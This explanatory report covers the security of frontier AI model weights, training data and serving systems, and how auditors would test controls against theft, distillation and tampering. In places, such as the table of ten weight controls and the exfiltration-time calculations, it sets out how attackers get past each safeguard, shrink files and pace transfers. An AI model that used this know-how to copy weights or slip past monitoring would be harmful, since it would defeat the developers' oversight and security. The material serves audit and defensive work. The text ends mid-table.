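# Confidentiality, integrity and availability for AI model weights and training data: which matters most to frontier developers, and how auditors would test each

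## The security triad, the audit test, and what a frontier developer has to protect

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three goals that information security sets for any asset. Practitioners call them the triad, or the CIA triad after their initials. An asset has confidentiality when only authorised people and systems can read or copy it. It has integrity when nobody has changed or destroyed it without authority, and availability when authorised users can use it when they need it. IT auditors, who check a company's security on behalf of people who cannot check it themselves, group most risks under the same three headings.

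A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its most valuable file is the model's weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training rather than written by a programmer, which makes it unusual by the standards of ordinary IT. The triad is decades older than any such file. How well it fits a frontier developer, and which of the three goals the company should put first, depend on exactly what confidentiality, integrity and availability mean.

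### The definitions

US federal law defines all three terms in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, which Congress added in 2014. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and the definition expressly includes personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a rating scheme from the US standards agency NIST, better known as FIPS 199, is based on nearly identical definitions from an earlier section of the Code.

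In this scheme destruction counts as a loss of integrity, so a saboteur who deletes a file damages both its integrity and its availability. Integrity also includes authenticity (the file is what it purports to be) and non-repudiation (a person cannot later deny an action, such as approving a payment). The EU training module *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, treats non-repudiation as a separate principle outside the triad. The module also counts accidental alteration as a failure of integrity, which matters because machines sometimes miscalculate.

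Each definition contains a term that the asset's owner has to define. The owner must decide who may see what for "authorized", who may change what for "improper", and how many minutes or days count as "timely". Until it does, an auditor has nothing to test against.

The threefold division goes back at least to the early 1970s, when many users had begun to share one computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, categories they credited to earlier specialists. One definition that Congress passed in November 2002, still in the U.S. Code (2012), included authentication as a fourth aim. The parallel definition in the U.S. Code's *§3542. Definitions* (2011), which NIST quoted in FIPS 199, listed only confidentiality,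 integrity and availability. Congress repealed both definitions in 2014 and kept the shorter list.

### Rating a loss

An organisation that applies FIPS 199 estimates, for each type of information it holds, how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm its operations, its assets or individuals. A "limited" adverse effect is rated low, a "serious" one moderate, and a "severe or catastrophic" one high. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199*, NIST's bulletin on the scheme (Radack, 2004), explains these terms. At low, the organisation can still perform its primary functions, but noticeably less well. At moderate, its effectiveness falls significantly and people may suffer significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury. At high, it loses the ability to perform one or more primary functions, or people may die.

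The result is a security category (SC) with three entries:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Most systems hold several types of information, so a system's rating for each goal is the highest rating among those types. In Radack's example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information.

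NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then takes a second maximum. The highest of the three entries becomes the rating for the whole system, so one high entry makes it a high-impact system. NIST calls this rule the high water mark and justifies it on the grounds that a compromise of one goal usually ends up affecting the others. The rating determines which of three baseline sets of controls the organisation must start from. A control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as requiring a second person to approve access. However, the single rating no longer shows which goal produced it.

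Both standards bind federal agencies. NIST only encourages private companies in critical infrastructure to consider FIPS 200, so a frontier developer that rated its own weights this way would be doing so voluntarily.

A payroll database shows how the scheme works. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) gives provisional ratings for the information that agencies commonly hold. Compensation management, which includes running the payroll, is rated low for all three goals. Payments, which includes sending out the salaries, is rated low for confidentiality and availability but moderate for integrity. Small alterations can add up to serious overpayment, whereas payment processes can generally tolerate delay. A database used for both is therefore a moderate-impact system, solely because of its integrity rating.

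A payroll system's ratings depend on the data it holds. Disclosing bank account numbers could cause significant financial loss, and personal data can raise the confidentiality rating to moderate. At a few employers, criminals might retaliate against staff or a foreign intelligence service might target them. Stine and colleagues rate the confidentiality of names and home addresses as high in these cases, because disclosure could lead to deaths. The whole payroll system then becomes high-impact, even though its integrity and availability ratings haven't changed.

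### How an auditor tests a control

A rating records how much harm a loss would do, and an auditor checks whether the organisation has guarded against that loss. The auditor starts with criteria, the standard or stated policy to judge against, then identifies the controls that are supposed to satisfy them and tests those controls. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), published by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, divides the testing into design, implementation and operating effectiveness.

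Suppose the payroll policy is that nobody may change an employee's bank details without a manager's approval. To test the design, an auditor checks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. The design fails if the clerk who enters a change can also approve it, even if the clerk is honest. To test implementation, the auditor checks whether the approval step exists in the live software. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether a manager approved every change over a period, such as January to December, including changes made the week the usual manager was on holiday.

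Financial auditors, who in the United States follow the audit regulator PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), have four techniques for answering that last question, and IT auditors use the same ones:

- **Inquiry.** The auditor asks the payroll clerk and the manager how a change gets approved.
- **Observation.** The auditor watches them process one.
- **Inspection.** The auditor draws a sample of the year's changes from the system log and looks for an approval that predates each of them.
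- **Re-performance.** The auditor carries out the control independently, for instance by checking a sample of new account numbers against the employees' original requests, and compares results.

The evidence generally gets stronger down the list. Inquiry, which means asking management, is not sufficient by itself, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US auditors' organisation. Observation covers only the day the auditor was present, when people tend to be careful. A manager's initials on a monthly payroll review are little or no evidence that the review worked. The auditor needs to see which discrepancies the manager looked for, which were found, and how the manager resolved them.

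The other two goals need different tests on the same database. For confidentiality, the auditor could export the list of accounts that can read salary records and compare it with the list of staff whose jobs require that access. An account belonging to someone who left in March would be a finding. For availability, the auditor could have the company restore last night's backup onto a spare machine and compare how long that takes with the target in the company's own policy. A written recovery plan would show at most that the recovery process is well designed, not that it works.

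Radack has assessors establish that controls are in place correctly, operate as intended and produce "the desired outcome". The third test matters because a control can fail to achieve its purpose even when people follow it faithfully. The desired outcome is easy to state for payroll but harder for a neural network.

### What a frontier developer holds

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, through multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a guess at the next fragment of text. The weights begin as random values. During training, software repeatedly measures how wrong the model's guesses are and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The code that does the arithmetic is comparatively short and can't make useful guesses without the weights. RAND, the US research organisation,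 points out that the weights embody the developer's large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, so whoever holds them holds the product of that spending. They are also portable, since a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fits in a 200-gigabyte file.

Auditors can't interpret a change to a weights file the way they can interpret a change to a program. If someone edits payroll software to pay 1.6 times the hourly rate after forty hours instead of 1.5, comparing the two versions shows the change, and anyone who knows the programming language can see what it means. If one weight goes from 0.0132 to 0.0135, a comparison still shows the change, but nobody can tell from the number alone what the model will do differently, if anything. The difference arises, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), because programmers write a conventional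 program's instructions explicitly, whereas a model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but doctored training data leaves no such line to flag. Researchers do search weights for malicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods significantly underdeveloped.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers need checkpoints because training is long and hardware is unreliable. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes facilities where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and where the failure of a single machine can halt a training run that lasts weeks. With a recent checkpoint, engineers lose hours of work instead of the whole run. But each checkpoint is another file to protect. The developer may hold many of them, and a late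 one may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

Training data is mostly web text, including public computer code. Developers also license data from publishers and other owners under contracts that limit its use. Human feedback consists of people's ratings of model answers and answers that people write as demonstrations. There is much less of it, but it strongly affects how the finished model behaves. Developers also train models on the output of existing ones, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and any fault in the existing model can pass into the new one. Engineers keep all of this data in raw form and also convert it into tokens, the text fragments on which the model trains.

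The serving system is everything between the weights and the customer. As Guo and Tomlinson describe it, a request arrives at a gateway, which can limit how many requests a customer sends, screen the content, and route the request to a suitable server. There the weights are held in fast memory beside the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The answer returns by the same route, and the operator often logs both the request and the answer. Because the weights are in working memory as well as in storage, checking the stored file does not cover the copy in use.

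RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* gives a different list of things to protect: algorithms, computing power, data, and the staff with privileged access. Weights, training data and the serving system are a narrower set, in which staff and computing hardware matter mostly as routes by which something goes wrong. The usual security standards don't supply either list. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes, among other gaps, that these standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. The standards were not written with AI training in mind, so an auditor who starts from one of them has to add these assets.

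### Three assets, three requirements

A developer can fail to meet each of the three goals for each of the three assets, which gives nine kinds of failure. The examples draw on threats described by Guo and Tomlinson and by Banerjee and Aarne.

| Asset | Confidentiality fails | Integrity fails | Availability fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | A thief copies the file and runs the model on other machines. | Someone alters or replaces the file, and the developer goes on using it as the approved version. | A storage fault leaves engineers unable to load the weights when a server or a training run needs them. |
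| Training data | An insider leaks a dataset that contains private records or licensed text. | An attacker plants documents in the collection, and the next model learns from them. | An attack on a live data feed keeps material from reaching a training run in time. |
| Serving system | One customer reads remnants of another's data in the memory of a shared chip. | Staff put an unapproved model into production by mistake. | A flood of requests that take heavy computation slows the service or shuts it down. |

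Real incidents do not always fit in one cell. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers corrupted a model by disturbing the memory of the chip running it. The weights lost integrity inside the serving system, while the file in storage was unchanged. They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gets arithmetic wrong without any warning. This can corrupt training data or a model's output even when there is no attacker.

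The federal definition fits the training-data integrity cell least well. When an attacker posts misleading text on a public website and a developer collects it, the developer's copy matches the original exactly. Nobody has modified a record without authority, so the data would pass a test that checks only for changes after collection. The grid also does not cover a related problem, failure of behavioural integrity. This occurs when a model acts in ways the developer neither specified nor disclosed, even though its weights may be bit for bit the ones the developer approved.

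## Confidentiality of weights: theft, unauthorised use and copying through outputs

A developer that calls its model confidential may mean that nobody has copied the weights file, that nobody is using the model without permission, or that nobody is reproducing the model's abilities from its answers. A developer can fail at one of these while succeeding at the others. Someone who copies the file can run the model on rented machines, without the developer's filters, for as long as they like. Someone who steals a password can use the model only through the developer's servers and until the developer cuts them off. A rival that trains its own model on a large collection of the original's answers never holds the original weights, but may end up with a model that does many of the same things.

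The federal definition of confidentiality concerns access to information and its disclosure, so it best fits theft of the weights by copying the file. A log of who opened the weights would record that access, but not unauthorised use of the model or copying through its outputs.

### A stolen key and an untouched file

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies, whose staff rate and write training examples, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. A key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify itself to the server. This one gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran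 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second report on the risks of its models.

The contractors didn't reach the weights or any customer data, so Mythos Preview stayed confidential in the sense that nobody copied the file. But unauthorised people could use the model for about two weeks, and during that time Anthropic lost control over the ability that had led it to restrict access. Anthropic reacted within 90 minutes once it knew, but an auditor would be more interested in the two weeks before that. Records of access to the weights can't show whether the contractors also saved enough answers to train another model.

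Anthropic's later models show why permission to use a model needs its own controls. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 generally and offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation, but both have the same weights. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5 has a broader set of classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. The two products therefore differ only in the software around the weights, and someone who stole the weights would get the model without that software.

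### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights provides a widely used scale for the security of the weight file itself. The report focuses on weights partly because they are expensive to produce. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the file pays only the running cost. At least one leading model, and arguably a second, had permanently leaked by 2024. RAND cites press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

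RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, from stolen passwords and tampered software supplies to data-centre break-ins and bribed staff. Different attackers can manage different vectors, so RAND also divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level is the protection that would probably stop the matching class.

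| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Assumed resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
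| SL5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between levels are very uneven, and a developer at SL3 is still a long way from SL4. The attackers SL4 is meant to stop have ten times as many people and ten times the budget of those at SL3, as well as a government's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It included an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several reported cases that aren't public. The experts then estimated which class of attacker could carry out each attack, and RAND took a rough average of their estimates. Most experts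 commented on only a minority of the attacks, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. The scale is useful as a common vocabulary for describing who a developer is defending against. It is much weaker as a measurement, because nobody has observed an SL5 company withstand an attack by a thousand-person operation.

RAND also limited the report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and set aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access. A company could therefore reach SL4 and still give a contractor an access key for the wrong model.

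RAND's levels are benchmarks, but an auditor needs requirements to test. An SL5 standard that appeared in May 2026 builds on RAND's top level. RAND has since extended its approach to algorithmic insights, a developer's unpublished discoveries about how to build and train models more effectively. These may be harder to protect than weights. In its 2024 report, RAND had already explained why the same applies to a closely related secret, the model's architecture, which is the structure into which training fits the weights. An architecture is far smaller than the weights, so an engineer can memorise it, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. By contrast, most staff who use the weights never need to read the weights file, because they can work through an interface that returns answers without letting them copy the file.

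The difference affects what an attacker has to break into. In October 2026, outside testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service where its staff work, through flaws in third-party software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest hack of the period and noted that OpenAI also relies mainly on Slack. A chat channel is unlikely to contain a terabyte of weights, but it could easily contain a paragraph explaining why last month's training run went better than expected.

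### Ten controls and the way round each

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on its weights. They are part of ASL-3, a set of protections Anthropic applies to its more capable models. Each control can be bypassed in some way that another control has to cover.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Fast copying of a multi-terabyte file | A slow transfer that nobody notices |
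| Approval by a second employee | One person or one stolen account reaching the weights alone | Two people who collude, or an approver who doesn't look |
| Binary allowlisting, which lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices | Malware, however it arrives | Misuse of an approved program |
| Hardware security keys | Fake login pages that collect passwords | Someone who takes over a session after the login |
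| Device authorisation | Logins from machines the company doesn't manage | A managed machine under an attacker's control |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter | Routes that don't use cloud storage |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Long use of a stolen credential | Whatever an attacker can do within the hour |
| Network segmentation | Movement from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | An attacker who starts in the sensitive one |
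| Central monitoring with automated anomaly detection | Nothing directly, but it alerts staff who can act | Theft that resembles ordinary work |
| Network source policies | Use of stolen credentials from the attacker's own machines | Use from inside an approved network |

If an attacker tricks an engineer into opening a malicious attachment, allowlisting should stop the program from running. If the attacker runs it anyway and copies the credential that keeps the engineer logged in, the source policies should reject that credential when it arrives from an unfamiliar network. An attacker who works from the engineer's own laptop avoids that check, but still needs one of the engineer's colleagues to approve access to the weights, and must then move a very large file out through a narrow connection while software looks for unusual traffic. Each layer of this approach, which security specialists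 call defence in depth, delays the attacker and creates another chance of discovery.

The layers work less well against staff. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. It defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The definition requires no special skill. The approval rule applies to people who request access, a group that Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop. It probably still deters some of them, and it leaves a record.

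Anthropic says that it considered six categories of attack, including physical ones, but none of the ten listed controls deals directly with someone who walks into a data centre and removes a disk. The company chose which controls to mention, so it may well have others. The August report lists the same ten with caveats on six, but Anthropic has redacted the caveats, and according to ai.rud.is the public version doesn't identify which six controls they apply to. Withholding the details of a weakness is reasonable, but it means that a reader can't tell whether, say, second-person approval covers every copy of the weights or only most of them.

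All ten controls protect the file or the accounts that can reach it, but the contractors in the April incident needed neither the file nor those accounts. Source policies come closest to addressing the problem, because they are meant to make a stolen credential useless elsewhere. However, the contractors' requests came through the labelling companies' environment, from which Anthropic expected requests.

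### What a bandwidth limit buys

Most of the controls either work or fail, whereas a limit on outbound traffic buys a measurable amount of time. If a model has N weights stored at b bits each, and the connection carries r bits per second, then the time to copy the file is

t = N × b / r

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could transfer the file in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which fits within one night. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days.

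A thief can shorten this by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Developers also use it to make models cheaper to run. The compressed model usually performs a little worse, but a thief may accept that.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

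So a developer that plans around 18.5 days may have fewer than five. However, the thief must compress the weights inside the developer's network, which takes computing power and gives the monitoring software another activity to detect.

Lowering the limit further would eventually delay answers to customers. If the service produces a million tokens a second at its busiest, at roughly four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second. If on average half of that capacity is idle, a thief who uses only the idle half has 16 megabits per second and can take the full 2 terabytes in 11.6 days. A developer can do better by allowing the machines that hold the weights to send text to the gateway and nothing else. RAND makes the related point that the need for online availability limits how far a developer can isolate its models.

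No practical bandwidth limit makes theft impossible. A thief willing to take a year needs only about half a megabit per second, or an eighth of a megabit for the 4-bit version. The limit's value depends on whether the company would notice and react before the transfer finished. A limit of 10 megabits per second is very useful if the company investigates odd traffic within a day, but does little if it reviews its logs monthly. The calculation also assumes that all outbound routes share one limit. If ten machines can each send 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes less than two days instead of 18.5.

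### Where protection stood in December 2026

Anthropic's August report repeats the exclusions in its February one. ASL-3 protects weights against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states whose hackers can chain together zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against these excluded attackers.

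On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters repeated the claim in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, carried by The Jerusalem Post, but could not verify it independently.

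Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to any precise rating. Without access, an assessor can judge whether the published controls are well designed, but can't check that they exist everywhere or worked all year.

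The objection has less force against the main finding. SL4 requires stopping a leading state agency, and Anthropic says such attackers are out of scope. Anthropic also excludes sophisticated insiders, which might explain the words "just below", because RAND puts insiders in the class that SL3 has to withstand. Anthropic's own statements therefore support roughly the same conclusion as the anonymous ones. The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner.

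These attackers are real. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-driven tool to breach sensitive networks at the CIA and the FBI. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has had decades less time than those agencies to prepare for foreign intelligence services.

Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do a lot more and should have to. If security slows a company down but not its rivals, the company has a reason to do less than it could, and a legal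 requirement on everyone would weaken that reason.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, because new computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies and because attackers benefit from better models faster than defenders do. It also argues that theft becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and make outputs less useful for copying, since these measures make it harder to use the model without safeguards through ordinary customer access.

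### Copying through answers

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Developers routinely do it with their own models, to make a small model that is inexpensive to run behave more like a large one. A rival can do it without permission by sending the target model many questions in the areas the rival cares about, storing the answers, and training its own model to give similar answers to similar questions. This copies the original model's behaviour, but the new model's weights will look nothing like the original's and may not even be the same in number.

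Keeping the weights file secret doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the developer sells the answers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them brings a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. If a transcript averages 20,000 tokens, at four bytes each, 10,000 of them come to 800 megabytes, which is 2,500 times smaller than the 2-terabyte weights file. They would pass through the 10-megabit limit in about 11 minutes. In practice they wouldn't have to evade any control, because the gateway would send them out as ordinary answers.

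US agencies warned about distillation in September 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) described a case of illicit distillation involving a model from the company's most capable class, Fable and Mythos. The best public indication of scale dates from February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would barely have hindered the three developers.

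Distillation has limits. A distiller needs a competent model to start from and the computing power to train it, and that model learns mainly about the kinds of question the distiller asked. The developer can also make its own model's outputs less informative. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is especially valuable to a copier because it shows how to reach the result. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, by default since Claude Opus 4.

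When a model works on a long task, the short remarks it writes between actions also reveal some of the same thinking. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to replace remarks of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. To test its defences, the company did what a distiller would do, training base models, which have had no training as assistants, on real transcripts and measuring how much they improved. With the defences on, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. A bug weakened the paraphrasing on one of Fable 5's services for a few days after its launch. In mid-July 2026 the full set of defences covered only Fable 5, and ai.rud.is quotes Anthropic as calling them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion.

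This approach depends on the reasoning staying hidden, and that can fail even when the weights are secure. In October 2026 the security firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. Researchers could use the flaw to move reasoning from one model to another. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could make distillation cheaper.

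The remaining defence is to notice the copying while it happens, and that means keeping records. One question about a programming problem looks innocent, and so do most of the other 9,999. The pattern appears only when someone compares requests over days and across accounts. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Its stated reason is to detect attacks spread over many requests, such as hacking campaigns, but the same records would help against distillation. Customers who had arranged for the company to keep nothing will lose that arrangement, and the logs become one more confidential asset that the company has to guard. Here the confidentiality of the model competes with the confidentiality of the people who use it. (Answers can also reveal pieces of a model's training data, which is a separate problem.)

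### Testing who can reach the weights

As with the payroll database, an auditor could begin by comparing the accounts that can reach the weights with the people whose jobs require it. These accounts can be hard to list. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so permissions may be spread across several systems. Some accounts belong to software, such as backup jobs and AI agents, and an administrator who can't read the weights may be able to give someone else access. The auditor should build the list from the systems' own permission settings rather than accept one from management. The auditor also needs an inventory of the copies, because controls on the released model don't protect a late checkpoint saved in a researcher's folder.

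Auditors can make the same comparison for permission to use the model. The auditor lists every active key, including those held by outside companies, and tries each type of key on each restricted model. Someone who did this in April 2026 might have found that a labelling company's key gave access to Mythos Preview. Even a fully accurate list of people with access to the weights could have missed this.

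The two lists describe only a single moment, so to test whether second-person approval worked all year, the auditor can take records of actual access to the weights and look for an approval for each one. Starting from the approvals instead would miss anyone who got access without approval. For each access, the auditor then checks that someone other than the requester approved it beforehand and that the access ended when it was supposed to. The auditor can also re-perform the control by requesting access with a test account and trying to approve the request from the same account.

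Auditors usually test a sample, which can be badly misleading for weights. If 5% of accesses lacked approval, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, so a sample of that size is a reasonable test of whether staff generally follow the rule. But if only ten of the year's 10,000 accesses lacked approval, the sample would miss all ten about 94% of the time. Exceptions this rare would cause only small losses in payroll, but a single unapproved access could be enough to steal the weights. Since the records are electronic, the auditor should have a program check every one of them.

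### Trying to take something out

An auditor can check the design of a bandwidth limit by reading its settings. To test whether the limit works, the auditor can try to move a harmless dummy file out of the protected environment, with the developer's agreement and a few senior people informed in advance. The file should be as large as the real weights file and contain random numbers, which can't be compressed without loss in transit. It should also sit in the same storage as the weights and carry the same labels, because a rule that looks for those labels would otherwise ignore it.

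The auditor records how fast the file moved, when the first alert appeared, and when a person responded. Suppose the limit holds the transfer to 10 megabits per second and someone stops it after three days. By then 324 gigabytes have left, which is 16% of the full-size file but 65% of a 4-bit version. After five days, the entire 4-bit version would have left. The policy should therefore state a maximum response time, based on the smallest version of the model that would be worth stealing. Repeating the test with the file split into smaller pieces and sent over several connections at once would also show whether the limit applies to the total.

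A blocked dummy shows that the routes the auditor tried were closed on the day of the test. It provides no evidence about routes nobody thought of, or about someone carrying out a disk by hand.

An outside red team, hired or invited by the company to attack it, can look for those other routes. In September 2026 three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude, a rival's model, to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attack was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company rewards people who find and report flaws. An intrusion is not necessarily a theft of weights, and an auditor would want to know how many more barriers the intruders would have had to pass to reach the file. Even so, a team of three is nearer the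 bottom of RAND's scale than the top.

A red team that gets in proves that a path exists, but how much a failed attempt shows depends heavily on who made it. If ten people work for three months and find nothing, that is decent evidence of protection against attackers of that size, which is roughly SL3. It is very weak evidence of protection at SL4 and almost no evidence at SL5, since no company can hire a thousand people with a state's resources to attack it. The auditor's report should therefore state the team's size, time and starting access next to its findings.

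Tests of this kind also can't show that no theft took place, because copying a file leaves the original where it was. An auditor may find evidence of copying, but clean results support at most the conclusion that the controls worked when tested and that the logs contain no sign of it. Someone could have altered the logs, and they don't cover a checkpoint taken before they began.

### Testing for bulk querying

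Distillation needs its own test, because every request involved may come from a paying customer with a valid key. With the developer's permission, the auditor can open a few dozen accounts under different names and use them to send a coordinated set of questions, chosen as a distiller would choose them, at volumes that look normal for each account. The auditor then checks whether the company links the accounts and how many answers it has given out by that point. Anthropic's threshold of 10,000 transcripts is a natural pass mark. Finding the accounts after 2,000 answers would show that the control works, but finding them after 50,000 would be too late to prevent a copy.

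The auditor should also review a sample of past alerts to see what the analysts concluded and whether they closed one account or looked for others like it. To test the answers themselves, the auditor can repeat Anthropic's experiment of training a base model on transcripts with the defences on and off. The auditor should repeat this test after each major release, because the paraphrasing failed for a few days on a service that had just launched. If the trained model improves almost as much with the defences on as with them off, the summaries aren't protecting much. If it improves far less with them on, the summaries are working against the auditor's training method, though a determined rival may have a better one.

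## Integrity of weights: is the approved model the one being served?

Altering a weights file, unlike copying it, leaves a trace in the file that a developer can detect with a quick calculation. This calculation tests file integrity, meaning whether the stored or loaded weights are bit for bit the ones the developer approved. But the weights are only one part of the service customers use. In the best-documented failures so far, the service's answers changed even though nobody is known to have altered the weights.

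### Proving that a file is the approved one

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which engineers write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one weight in a trillion gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An engineer who recorded the hash on the day of approval can recompute it months later and compare 64 characters instead of 2 terabytes.

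A recorded hash doesn't help if an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the hash, so developers add a digital signature. The signer computes it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. Because a model consists of many files, the format lists each file and its hash in a manifest and signs the whole manifest once. The check therefore fails if someone edits the weights or swaps the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens.

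Thieves can steal a private key, and insiders can misuse one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends certificates that last only long enough to sign one model and that name the person or training job behind the signature. A log then records every signing. The log can't stop a rogue insider from signing a doctored model, but colleagues who read it can see the signing. The format also works with a private log, which would suit a developer that wants to keep its unreleased models secret.

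Finally, when a server loads the weights, it recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and does not start if either check fails. At 2 gigabytes per second, one processor would hash a 2-terabyte model in about 17 minutes, and several processors sharing the files would take less time.

Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work on the signing software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 in April 2025. According to HiddenLayer, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. Those sites offer models for public download. A frontier developer keeps its weights secret, but it has a similar problem because it may send them to several cloud companies' data centres, each of which needs to confirm that the right file arrived.

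Hardware attestation extends the check from the file to the machine. A chip with this feature runs a program in a protected area and issues a certificate identifying it, signed with a key that can be traced to the chip's maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as assurance that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. This covers the weights only if the program checks their signature when it loads them.

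| Step | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier. | Who that was, and whether the recorded hash is genuine |
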